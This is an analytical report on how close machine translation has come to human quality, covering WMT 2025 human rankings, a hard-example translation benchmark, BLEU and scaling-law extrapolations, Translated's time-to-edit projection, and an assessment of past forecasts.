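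The table below groups the 15 language pairs by who rated them, and is calculated from the scores that Kocmi and colleagues published. A range of ranks means that a statistical test could not separate the human translation from those ranked next to it.

| Languages | Best machine's lead over human | Rank of human translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional translators or linguists as raters** | | |
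| English to Chinese | +6.3 | 11–13 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | −0.6 | 1–3 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −0.9 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | −3.4 | 1 |
| English to Estonian | −4.3 | 1 |
| English to Icelandic | −9.9 | 1 |
| **Crowd workers, researchers, students and others as raters** | | |
| English to Russian | +12.9 | 9–11 |
| Czech to German | +7.9 | 9–12 |
| English to Serbian | +5.5 | 6 |
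| English to Czech | +4.2 | 3–4 |
| English to Ukrainian | +3.0 | 5–8 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | +2.8 | 4–6 |
| English to Bhojpuri | +2.3 | 2–3 |
| English to Maasai | +0.2 | 2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | −1.5 | 1 |

The human translation came first or tied for first in five of the six language pairs rated by professionals, but in only one of the other nine. If the type of rater made no difference, a split this uneven in the humans' favour would happen by chance about once in 90 times. The split also fits Freitag and colleagues' finding that crowd workers miss much of what separates professional translations from machine output.

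The two groups also differ in their languages, so the raters may not fully explain the results. Icelandic and Estonian have much less training text than Russian or German, and machines may translate into them less well. Chinese doesn't fit the pattern either, since machines won easily there with professional raters.

Some of the machines' leads may be less reliable than they appear. The largest was in Russian, but two automatic judges also gave the Russian human translation the lowest average score of the 13 they rated, so the translation agency may have done poor work. Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator each for Czech to German and English to Czech. The two Ukrainian raters took about 0.3 seconds per source word, roughly long enough to read the source once.

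Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine overall, ranking first or joint first among the machines in 14 of 16 language pairs (one pair, English to Italian, had no human translation). Much smaller models came close. Algharb, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, won English to Chinese, and the 7-billion-parameter Shy-hunyuan-MT tied with the human translation in Korean. WMT's automatic ranking had placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every pair but one, but the raters usually placed it lower. Its developers had trained it to score well on automatic evaluators similar to those used for the ranking.

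### Showing raters several translations at once

An ESA rater normally sees one translation at a time and may miss an error that a second version would make obvious. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the method that shows several translations of the same document side by side. Raters mark errors in each translation and score it in steps of five, on a scale with written descriptions. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means that a translation needs light proofreading, and 85 or more means it needs little or none.

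In one study, professional translators rated 97 passages from news, videos and social media, using ten existing English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025, nine by machines and one by a professional. Showing raters three translations at once worked best. It reduced the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, and the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17.

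| English to Japanese | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official WMT 2025 result | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 1st of 19 |
| New method, one translation at a time | 75.5 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 5th of 10 |
| New method, three at a time | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 3rd of 10 |

The human translation fell from first to fifth even when raters saw one translation at a time, almost as in the official test. The new test left out the fiction, which may explain part of the drop. The raters may explain the rest, since WMT's Japanese raters had agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of 0.28).

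When raters saw three translations at once, Gemini led the human by only 1.9 points. This could easily be chance, because the raters differed so much and there were so few passages. The human translation had trailed by 4.9 points when raters saw one at a time, so seeing the alternatives seems to have helped it. By the written descriptions, both averages fall between "needs light proofreading" and "needs little or none", so neither the professional nor the best machine consistently delivered text ready to print.

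### What changed at WMT in 2026

WMT adopted the side-by-side method for 2026. Its conference is scheduled for 28 and 29 October in Budapest (WMT, 2026). *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) lists the results paper, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", as still to appear. Until the results paper is published, the 2025 results are the latest official human rankings.

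"Dynamic" refers to how the organisers share out raters' time. In 2025 they used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate, which risked excluding a good system that the metrics scored too low. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every system except obvious failures, and to sample the weaker ones less as results came in. The organisers also attached instructions to the texts, such as to use a formal tone, follow a glossary or keep the author's internet slang, and failing to follow an instruction counts as an error.

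WMT also changed its human references. It expected to have none for some language pairs, and the references for the rest would be machine translations that people had post-edited or that a program had selected and reviewed. Cost is one likely reason, since raters in a side-by-side test judge against the source and don't need a reference. Quality is probably another, because reference translations written from scratch often contain errors, and an editor who starts from a strong machine draft may make fewer.

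The change makes parity harder to interpret. If a machine loses to a post-edited translation, a human editor can still improve machine output, but a human working alone might not do better. WMT also entered some translations made from scratch, so machines can be compared with translators working alone, as in earlier years, once the human ratings are available.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

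WMT measures average quality on texts that nobody wrote to trick a machine. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) instead collected texts that leading systems fail to translate. They argue that ordinary tests have become too easy and their scores too vague. In the WMT passage about "travelling beautifully", for instance, raters scored the four translations between 70 and 100, and an automatic metric gave the highest score to the translation that raters liked least.

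From May to September 2026, contributors submitted examples through a website. A contributor wrote a text and a correct translation of it, and the site showed up to ten machine translations. The contributor then wrote rules for what a translation had to get right, for example that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. A language model checked every translation against the rules. The site accepted an example only if the human translation passed and all but two of the ten machine translations failed. A second contributor who knew both languages then reviewed the example for fairness. Contributors made about ten attempts for each example they submitted.

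The first release has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, about three-quarters of them for translation into English. Many depend on metaphors, cultural knowledge or words with several meanings. The Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" asks for the English word for *formaggio*. Most systems translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. In a Korean dialogue, a fruit seller addresses an elderly customer as *halmeoni*, literally "grandmother", and most systems' translations wrongly presented the two as relatives. Other examples are more like puzzles, such as translating an English sentence without vowels into a German sentence without vowels.

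These are the pass rates on 911 of the hardest text-only examples. A translation passes only if the language model Gemma 4 judges that it satisfies all the rules for its example.

| Translator | Pass rate | Shown to contributors? |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1% | wrote the examples |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | no |
| Kimi K3 | 17.9% | no |
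| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3% | yes |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | yes |

The site rejected any example whose human translation didn't pass, so the gap between 99.1% and 43.8% doesn't measure how much better humans translate. The entry rule also limited the machines' scores, because if at most two of ten translations can pass, the ten systems can't average more than about 20%, however good they are on ordinary text. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues call the collection a stress test and don't present it as an estimate of typical quality.

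The comparison between machines is more informative. Contributors never saw 19 of the 29 models tested, and none of those 19 passed more than 21% of the examples, so the examples are hard for more than just the systems on the website. But the results are already a little old, since the only Claude models tested are Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Developers can submit newer models to a public leaderboard.

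Another experiment suggests that models often have the knowledge they need but don't notice the problem. When the researchers included the rules in the instructions, the language models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it rose only to 13%. Some of the human-written rules almost state the answer, such as one saying that *babka* means a pastry, so the 90% overstates what the models know.

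To check the human translations independently, 22 people fluent in both languages rated 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

| Average score, 0–100 | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Without the rules, the raters scored the human translations only 4.4 points higher than Gemini's, on texts chosen because machines fail on them. With the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points. The raters working without the rules had either missed the errors or thought them minor. If they missed them, ordinary human evaluations would also be missing serious errors by strong systems. But the people who wrote the rules also wrote the human translations, so the scores given with the rules favour the humans, and the smaller gap is the fairer estimate.

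### Languages with little training text

Bhojpuri and Maasai had the least training text of the languages rated at WMT in 2025, but their results were very different. Gemini's Bhojpuri translations scored 94.9, ahead of the human translations' 92.6, and the four raters agreed closely. Bhojpuri is related to Hindi and uses the same script, which probably helps.

Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations "largely unusable". Both the machine and human translations into Maasai scored very low, but these scores are hard to interpret because raters marked only about 1.4 errors per Maasai passage, compared with nearly five per Icelandic passage, and Icelandic scored far higher. The raters for Maasai may have marked whole passages as one error, or used the scale differently.

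The main difficulty with Egyptian Arabic was choosing the right variety of Arabic. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which educated Egyptians can read, so these translations may convey the gist but still fail the task. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, close to the human translation's 78.5, but Gemini scored 60.6, and nine of the 18 machine systems scored below 5.

Machine translation can lose even the gist of a sentence in the smallest languages. Asked to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a Tanzanian language, into Arabic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Have you seen the rabbit?" A Hausa sentence in the *Last Translation Benchmark* means that it is raining torrentially this season. Google Translate produced "This monsoon is marked", and GPT-5.4 Mini described the rain as falling "in patches". Contributors picked these sentences because systems failed on them, so the examples don't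 show how often such errors happen.

### Fiction

Fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text at WMT in 2025. The best system averaged 98 on stories translated from English into Japanese and Chinese, and 96 into Czech, compared with 84 to 88 for speech translated into the same languages. Speech was hardest, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

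This is weak evidence that machines can translate literature. All the English fiction came from two chapters of one amateur story on a fan fiction site. The organisers had selected difficult texts for news and speech, but they had too few stories to do the same for fiction. A rater who looks for errors may also give full marks to a translation that is correct but dull, and Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture the author's voice or the reader's enjoyment.

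A follow-up on the Serbian translations tried to measure something closer to style. The translation researcher who re-marked 40 documents also marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its full meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. A mid-ranked system called GemTrans had the most, at 5.7%, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. By this measure, the best machines came fairly close to the human translator. However, one person made all the judgements, and only some of the documents were fiction.

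### Law, medicine and other high-stakes uses

WMT's 2025 results are weak evidence of how well machines translate legal or medical text. The organisers chose kinds of text that raters could judge without specialist knowledge, which ruled out contracts and patient records. In tests that year, other researchers found that leading systems still had trouble with specialist terms, unusual input and grammatical gender in some languages.

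High-stakes users also need to know how often a translation contains a dangerous mistake, which an average score doesn't measure. The official English-to-Japanese ranking used about 190 passages per system. Even if a system had made no serious mistakes in those passages, its true rate could plausibly be as high as one passage in 60. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 passages without a serious mistake.

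Human translators make serious mistakes too. In three MQM datasets that list errors in names separately, name errors made up 3% to 15% of the errors in human reference translations, and raters graded at least 19% of those name errors as major. A fair test of high-stakes translation would compare human and machine translations of the same documents, each checked as it normally would be.

### Which standards machines meet

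The table below gives the best machine's result for each group. It relies mainly on WMT's 2025 evaluation, so it describes systems from mid-2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gaps. It omits amateur quality because none of these tests included translations by untrained bilinguals. The last column uses "often" because WMT found that at least one system scored 90 or more on most passages, though even the top system often scored lower. No system had reached general quality, because results varied so much between languages.

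| Languages and texts | Gist | Professional parity | Publishable without revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Yes | Yes, according to professional raters | Often |
| English to Korean | Yes | Probably: no significant difference from the human translation | Often |
| English to Japanese | Yes | Disputed: human first in one test, third in another | Often |
| English to Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian | Yes | Yes, but the raters were mostly not professional translators | Often |
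| Japanese to Chinese; English to Estonian and Icelandic | Yes | No | Less often |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Yes | Nearly, with one system | Less often |
| English to Bhojpuri | Yes | Yes, according to four crowd workers | Unclear |
| English to Maasai | No | No | No |
| Fiction in well-supported languages | Yes | Unclear: few marked errors, but little evidence on style | Not shown |
| Legal and medical documents | Probably | Not tested | Not tested |
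| Texts that depend on idiom, wordplay or an unstated fact | Often | No | No |

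## Can a quality trend be extended to a date?

One way to forecast human-quality translation is to extend a trend. A score has been rising for years, the forecaster marks the human level on the same scale, and a ruler gives the year in which the two meet. If machines score 80 and gain 2 points a year, and humans score 90, the answer is five years. The inference needs four premises:

1. The score measures the quality that the forecast is about.
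2. The score will keep rising at the same pace.
3. The human level has a fixed place on the scale.
4. The test texts resemble the work that people need translated.

### BLEU as the score

BLEU is an obvious score to extrapolate because it has long records. Gains of one or two points are unreliable evidence of better translation. A ten-point gain on the same texts almost certainly reflects an improvement, but the formula provides no way to calculate how much of the gap to a professional translator that gain closes.

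Setting the human level is a bigger problem. To mark it on a BLEU chart, a forecaster has to score one human translation against others, and the result depends on factors unrelated to quality, such as the number of references. Human ratings only partly solve this, because the quality of WMT's human translations varies from year to year. A machine could score above the human level one year and below it the next because the organisers had hired a better translator.

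The choice of texts can also shift the forecast date by years. Arabic scores in the NIST evaluations fell sharply in 2006, when the test began to include texts other than newswire. A forecast based only on newswire scores would have given too early a date for the translation of newsgroup posts.

### A backtest on one set of news stories

Steady growth is the easiest assumption to check against the past. WMT's 2014 English-to-German news test works well for this because researchers kept reporting scores on the same 2,737 sentences for years. At the end of 2015, someone could have drawn a line through the record scores so far and extended it to 2018.

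The scores in a trend have to be of the same kind. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish two kinds. Neural researchers usually scored "tokenised" text, which a program had already split into words and punctuation marks, while WMT scored finished text. The choice changes the score by about a point. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports 37.0 on tokenised text and 35.8 on finished text for the same English-to-French system.

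The table's four scores up to 2015 are tokenised. The first two appear in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (2014), the third is Luong and colleagues' own, and the fourth comes from *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) claimed the table's last score as a record.

| Published | System | BLEU |
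|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Phrase-based winner of that year's WMT contest | 20.7 |
| December 2014 | Eight neural networks with a vocabulary of 500,000 words | 21.6 |
| August 2015 | Eight neural networks with attention | 23.0 |
| November 2015 | Four neural networks trained partly on machine-translated text | 25.0 |
| August 2018 | Neural system using 226 million extra German sentences | 35 |

The best-fitting straight line through the four early scores is

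BLEU = 20.4 + 2.6 × (years since May 2014)

The line gives 31.5 for August 2018, 3.5 points below the actual record of 35. It doesn't reach 35 until December 2019, sixteen months late. If the 2018 score wasn't tokenised, the comparable figure would be about a point higher, and the line's error would be larger.

An error of sixteen months is respectable for a forecast, but this one is based on only four points. The usual formula for a 95% prediction interval gives a range of about 21.5 to 41.5 for 2018, from below the 2015 record to well above any score achieved. The forecast also depends on which points are used. The 25.0 comes from a revised version of the paper from June 2016, so a forecaster in 2015 may have seen a different figure. Without it, the line gives 28.5 for 2018 and reaches 35 only in early 2022. Someone who used just the best score of each calendar year, 21.6 and 25.0, would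 have predicted 35.2 for 2018, an accurate forecast based on only two points.

The list may also be missing some records. It leaves out a 2015 syntax-based statistical system that scored 22.6 by WMT's method, which is probably close to 24 when tokenised. Adding it would hardly change the trend line.

The forecaster could not have known what would produce the later gains. *Deep Neural Machine Translation with Linear Associative Unit* (2017) lists Google's 2016 system as the best neural one on this task, and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) ranks the Transformer above it. Neither system existed in 2015. Luong and colleagues' results also show how uneven progress could be. Seven changes raised their system's score from 11.3 to 23.0, including 2.8 points from a first form of attention and 2.1 from combining eight networks. The record rose by much less over the same period, because most of those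 changes only helped their system catch up with others.

The line was too pessimistic here, but extrapolation was mostly too optimistic on NIST's progress test, where five series of scores cover 2008, 2009 and 2012. Extending each series' first-year gain to 2012 predicts the score of BBN's Arabic system exactly (49.5) but overestimates the other four by 1.3 to 7.6 points. A test set that researchers still cared about in 2018 is also a favourable choice for a backtest, since they might have dropped it sooner if scores had stalled.

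### What the inputs can predict

Translation scores rise because researchers spend more on text, computing and new methods, not because time passes. Some of these inputs have a fairly regular effect on scores.

One input to statistical translation was the amount of text used to train the language model. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained such models at Google on up to 2 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks) and stored up to 300 billion word sequences. At that size, the standard ways of estimating the probability of a sequence missing from the text took a lot of computation, so they used a cruder method they called Stupid Backoff. They found that it came close to a standard method in quality as the amount of text grew.

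*Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Gordon, Duh and Kaplan, 2021) summarises earlier studies of statistical and neural systems as showing that each doubling of paired text adds roughly the same number of BLEU points. For example, when Koehn and Knowles increased their English-to-Spanish text sixteenfold, to 385.7 million words, their neural system gained 5.4 points, or about 1.4 per doubling, and their phrase-based system gained 0.9 per doubling.

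This pattern can produce a straight line on a chart of scores by year. Suppose that

BLEU = a + b × log₂(D)

where D is the amount of text, b is the gain per doubling and a is a constant. If D doubles every T years, BLEU rises by b/T points a year. With a gain of 1.4 per doubling, text that doubles every year adds 1.4 points a year, and text that doubles every three years adds less than half a point. The straight line lasts only as long as the text keeps doubling. Ten more doublings of the text that Brants and colleagues used would take about 2,000 trillion tokens.

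Gordon and colleagues wanted a more exact relationship. They trained Transformers of six sizes on varying amounts of Russian, German and Chinese text paired with English, and measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words of the human translations. One formula fitted the results well:

L = [(N_C / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_C / D]^α_D

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable settings in the network (excluding those that represent the vocabulary) and D is the amount of training text in bytes. The other four symbols are constants that the researchers estimated for each language pair. When they re-estimated the two exponents from small fractions of the data, mostly 3% to 6%, the values hardly changed, so a team can use small experiments to predict the result of a large one.

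If the network is large enough for text to be the only limit, the formula reduces to L = (D_C / D)^α_D. For German, α_D was 0.35, so doubling the text multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.35), a cut of about 22%. BLEU then follows from the loss, roughly as

BLEU = C × e^(−kL)

with C and k again estimated from experiments. The fit was good for high scores and noisy below about 15.

For Tagalog and Swahili into English, the researchers used these formulas to estimate that spending $60,000 on human translation, at about 10 cents a word, would roughly double the available text and add 10 to 15 BLEU points. The forecast includes a language, a measure and a price, but no date, because the timing depends on when somebody pays for the translation. They also cautioned that a high test score is not the same as "solving translation", particularly in languages where the only test texts come from a narrow field.

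Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, did similar work at Google with bigger networks and 2.2 billion sentence pairs in English and German, enough that text was not the limit. They found that the encoder and the decoder needed separate terms:

L = α × (N̄_e / N_e)^p_e × (N̄_d / N_d)^p_d + L_∞

N_e and N_d are the sizes of the two parts, N̄_e and N̄_d are their sizes in a baseline network, and L_∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. The researchers estimated the constants from networks in which they had enlarged only one part. They then predicted the loss of networks with both parts enlarged, some much bigger than any used for the estimate, and the predictions accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss.

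But lower loss consistently came with higher BLEU scores only on test texts that were originally written in the target language and then translated into the source language. On texts originally written in the source language, loss kept falling as the networks grew, but BLEU stopped rising and then fell slightly. BLEURT, a learned metric, followed the same pattern. The experiment had no human raters, so the translations may have kept improving in ways that neither metric detected.

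BLEU stalled on texts originally written in the source language, which are the texts customers bring. This is a problem for anyone extending a BLEU trend, and it also affects the backtest. Before 2019, WMT's tests mixed these texts with texts translated into the source language, and the 2018 record came from a system trained on a great deal of original German. Part of the rise to 35 may therefore come from the translated texts, which customers would not bring.

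Each formula is reliable only under conditions like those in its experiments. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) notes that Gordon and colleagues used at most 50 million sentence pairs, which suits small languages better than large ones. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes the Google formula as assuming unlimited data and computing. To get a year from either formula, a forecaster also has to predict how fast the amount of text and the size of networks will grow. That is a prediction about budgets, and the experiments provide no evidence for it.

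### Time to edit

The best-known projection with an actual date comes from Translated, a translation company in Rome. It uses a measure called time to edit:

time to edit = seconds a translator spends on a segment / words in the segment

If a professional takes 40 seconds to check and correct a machine translation of a 20-word sentence, the time to edit is 2 seconds per word. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes records of over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom the company picked for their performance. The freelancers used Matecat, the company's editing program, to work on texts from literature to technical documents and speech transcripts.

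The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds at the start of 2023, according to The Next Web (2023). Translated calls the trend "surprisingly linear". It sets the human level at about one second per word, the time top professionals need to check a colleague's translation that needs no changes. It calls the point where the average reaches that level the "singularity".

Translated's press release *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI* (December 2022) put this point about six years away, though the company added that the exact date could vary. A month later, The Next Web put it at around five years. Extending the trend in a straight line gives a similar answer. Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds in seven and a half years, or 0.2 seconds a year, so the last second would take another five years, until the start of 2028.

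Time to edit satisfies several of the premises better than BLEU does. It measures something buyers pay for, it comes from real jobs, and the human level is on the same scale. No academic study has had nearly as many edits to work with.

However, Translated sells translation and develops its own translation system, so it benefits if people believe that machine output is nearly perfect and that Translated was the first to measure this. It also chose which records to count, and there seems to be no public copy that an outsider could use to recalculate the trend. The figures deserve about as much weight as a company's account of its own product. That is still some weight, because Translated also says it relies on the measure to run its business.

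Outside estimates allow a rough check of Translated's figure. Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* quotes trade estimates of 2,000 to 3,000 words a day for a translator working without machine output, and up to 7,000 with it. Over eight hours, 7,000 words is about 4 seconds per word, twice Translated's figure. The two are compatible if time to edit excludes breaks, research and a final read-through, and if Translated's freelancers are unusually quick. In that case, a fall from 2 seconds per word to 1 would save a customer much less than half the total working time.

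Translated's error counts make the remaining gap look wider than its editing times do. The company counted about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine output, 10 after one professional had reviewed it and 5 after a second review. Raw output therefore still had five times as many errors as text checked by one professional, even though editing time had fallen 60% of the way from 3.5 seconds to 1. Both measures can be accurate, since many errors take only a moment to fix.

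### Changes in texts, tools and editors

The mix of texts a company receives changes from year to year, and a shift from novels to product descriptions would reduce editing time even if the machine stayed the same. Translated tried to limit this by counting only jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and by leaving out large customers, whose specially adapted systems would have made the average look better. These choices are sensible, but they don't hold the kind of text constant, and the resulting date would apply at most to six languages in which machines already did well.

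Two other filters probably make progress look slower than it was. Translated dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, which were presumably more common when the machine output was worse. It also dropped every sentence that the translator left unchanged. For example, translators might at first leave 20 sentences in 100 unchanged, at 1 second per word, and spend 3.5 seconds per word on the rest. Later they might leave 60 unchanged, still at 1 second per word, and spend 2 seconds per word on the rest. If the sentences are equally long, the average over all of them falls from 3.0 to 1.4 seconds per word, or 53%, but Translated's measure falls from 3.5 to 2, or 43%.

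Dropping unchanged sentences also makes the comparison with humans odd, because the human figure of one second comes from translations that needed no changes, while the machine figure comes only from sentences that did. A perfect machine would leave no sentences to measure. Professional translators also make mistakes, so checking machine output could take no longer than checking a typical professional's work well before the published average reached one second. In this respect, the projected date may be too late.

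The editing program also improved over these years. Translated argues that this cannot have made much difference, because the time needed to check a perfect translation stayed stable. That is good evidence that the program did not make reading and confirming a sentence much faster, but weaker evidence about correcting one, where better shortcuts and suggestions would save the most time.

Translated reports that the number of errors in its translators' finished work did not change significantly, which counts against the idea that they became careless. They may still have become faster. People get quicker at post-editing with practice, and Translated chooses freelancers with a program that ranks them partly on past performance and punctuality, so the pool may have shifted towards fast workers.

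The smoothness of the trend is a reason for some suspicion. Translators used Google's statistical system in 2015 and 2016, then its neural one, and from 2018 increasingly used ModernMT, Translated's own system, which learns from their corrections. Translated expected a drop with each change but found none. It suggests this is because translators switched at different times, which may be right. But in the study of online courses by Castilho and colleagues, the change from statistical to neural output reduced German post-editing time by less than 3%. If that was typical, much of the fall from 3.5 seconds to 2 must have come from later improvements in the systems, or from the tools and the people.

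### A straight line towards a floor

Average editing time cannot keep falling at a constant rate. At 0.2 seconds a year, it would reach zero in 2033, but translators need some time to read each sentence. The decline has to flatten, and if it does so before the average reaches one second, the forecast date becomes much later. The table shows three paths that pass through 3.5 seconds in mid-2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023.

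| How the time falls | Value in spring 2019 | When it reaches 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| By the same number of seconds each year | 2.75 | Early 2028 |
| By the same percentage each year | 2.65 | 2032 |
| By the same percentage of what remains above 1 second | 2.58 | Never (1.1 seconds in late 2041) |

Halfway through the period, the three paths differ by less than 0.2 seconds. With so many edits, random noise in the averages should be far smaller than that, so Translated's observation that the trend is linear counts in favour of the first path. But a change in the customers or the editing program could easily bend the curve by 0.2 seconds, and the figures published so far don't show whether that happened.

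Translated's explanation for the straight line also makes the date depend on resources continuing to grow exponentially. The company supposes that each equal step needs exponentially more resources, and that the industry has supplied them: computing power that doubles every two years, algorithms that became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2019, and a volume of translated words that grows by 6.2% a year. This is the same reasoning as with BLEU and doublings of text. At 6.2% a year, the volume of translated words takes more than eleven years to double, so the line would have to depend mainly on the other two inputs.

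The projected date is still more than a year away, and news since 2023 is little help in judging the projection. In March 2026, OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) gave the current editing time as about 2 seconds, while the linear trend predicted 1.4. The newspaper was probably repeating the old figure, but if the figure was up to date, the decline had stopped. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, an undated page, claims a linear decline "for over a decade". Translated (2026) also cites blind comparisons on WMT's 2025 texts in which professional translators preferred Lara 3, the translation model it released in July 2026, to other AI systems. These comparisons can help a buyer choose between systems, but they don't show how close any of them is to a human translator.

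There seems to be no newer public figure for time to edit. If the straight-line trend has continued, it should be about 1.25 seconds per word in October 2026. Translated could check its forecast by publishing the current average, filtered as in 2022, and a second average that includes the sentences its translators did not edit.

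## The forecasts compared with what happened

### A scoring rule

Scoring a forecast fairly requires its target date, its standard of quality, its exact wording and its horizon, the number of years from the forecast to the target date. The wording determines how the forecast can be wrong. A forecast that something will happen "by 2029" is wrong only if it hasn't happened by then. A median estimate can be too early or too late. A sceptic's "not within ten years" is wrong only if the event happens within ten years.

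| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| About right | The event came by the deadline, or no more than a quarter of the horizon after it. For a median estimate, it came within a quarter of the horizon on either side. For a sceptic, it stayed away for as long as the sceptic said. |
| Too early | The event had still not happened a quarter of the horizon after the date. |
| Too late | The event came well before a median estimate, or during a period that a sceptic had ruled out. |
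| Open | The time allowed has not run out. |
| Not checkable | The forecast has no date, or its words allow two standards that lead to different verdicts. |

An eight-year forecast is therefore allowed to be two years late. The choice of a quarter is arbitrary, but doubling it would probably not change any of the "too early" ratings below. A forecast of "never" has no date, so later evidence can contradict it but can't confirm it.

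Exact words matter because forecasts change as people repeat them. President Clinton promised translating devices in his State of the Union address in January 2000. Silberman (2000), in *Talking to Strangers*, an article for the magazine Wired, quotes him as saying that they would work "as fast as you can speak". A Microsoft feature has "as fast as we can speak", so at least one quotation is inexact. That slip is harmless, but Silberman also writes that the ALPAC committee recommended cutting all funding for machine translation immediately, when it had endorsed continuing some of the research as science.

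### Translating telephones

Several forecasts since 1990 were about speech. In *MT at Your Service*, a magazine article apparently from 1993, Hovy wrote that "perhaps within a decade" machine translation would reach ordinary life through translating telephones, multilingual e-mail and machines that scan and translate letters. The e-mail part came true, at least for getting the gist of a message. From 1997, anyone could paste a message into AltaVista's Babel Fish, a free web service that ran on Systran.

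Telephone translation took longer to arrive. In July 1999 Gaston Bastiaens, who ran the Belgian speech-technology company Lernout & Hauspie, predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Universal translator may end foreign babble* that "five years from now" a person would speak English and someone in Beijing would hear Mandarin. He had just said that his company's text software worked well in limited subjects, so he may have meant conversations on limited subjects too.

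The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that spoken translation would be common by 2019, according to HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*. In that interview, from around 2011, he said that the application existed but was not "quite common yet". KUNC's *Machines Lost in Translation* (2015) reports that Microsoft had voice-to-voice translation apps by December 2015. In January 2019 Google added an interpreter mode to its home devices and suggested using it to check in at a hotel, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

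Everyday spoken translation therefore seems to have arrived between about 2011 and 2019. Hovy and Bastiaens predicted it several years too early. Kurzweil was about right if "common" means widely available. If it means that most people who need an interpreter use one of these devices, these articles contain no figures that would settle whether he was right.

One forecast from these years is impossible to score because it promised only a "prototype system", which could mean something that already existed. Silberman cites a 1998 Business Week report that AT&T and a Japanese research institute expected to have such a system for translating calls between Japanese and English by the end of 1999. He treats this as another failure. But a consortium founded by the same institute had already demonstrated telephone translation between English, German and Japanese, which Wired's *Machine Translation's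 Past and Future* (2000) lists under 1992.

That timeline continues to the year 2264, but its later entries are one journalist's work, not experts' predictions. Most are jokes, such as the completion of the Tower of Babel in 2043, so none of them should be counted when scoring the forecasts.

Other statements from the industry and the press set no date. *How to build a Babel fish* described universal translating devices as "on the verge of becoming a reality" thanks to statistical translation. Vikram Dendi, a strategy adviser at Microsoft Research, told KUNC in 2015 that "we really turned science fiction into a reality", though the station wrote that a true real-time universal translator was still science fiction. Barak Turovsky, who managed Google Translate, was more cautious in 2019, telling the Taipei Times that voice-enabled devices were at a very early stage and that translation would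 be a key part of their growth.

### Kurzweil on human quality by 2029

In the same interview, Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human levels of translation quality by 2029. He didn't set a test for this. He said that even the best translators cannot fully translate literature and that human translation is imperfect too, which suggests he was comparing machines with working professionals and not with an ideal. He also expected translators to keep their jobs and use the technology, as musicians had done with synthesizers.

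Machines reached professional parity in several major languages by 2024 or 2025, some years before Kurzweil's deadline, if that is what he meant. If he meant general quality, they have three more years and are still far from it in languages such as Maasai. Kurzweil based part of his confidence on the statistical methods of Franz Och, who later led the work on Google Translate, and expected quality to keep rising as the databases grew. The method changed completely a few years later, but more text continued to improve translation.

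### The sceptics

Few sceptics put dates on their forecasts. Smith (2001) wrote that nobody still thought high-quality machine translation of complex writing was achievable "in the short-to-medium term". That forecast was accurate, as phrase-based systems still needed heavy editing ten years later.

Others predicted that human-quality machine translation would never arrive, or was very far off. In his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*, the library scientist Mortimer Taube argued that translation is an intuitive process and that "machines are not capable of intuition". Silberman, who quotes this, summarises Taube as concluding that computers would never translate properly. Hofstadter was more cautious in 2018, calling good machine translation of jokes and novels "extremely far away".

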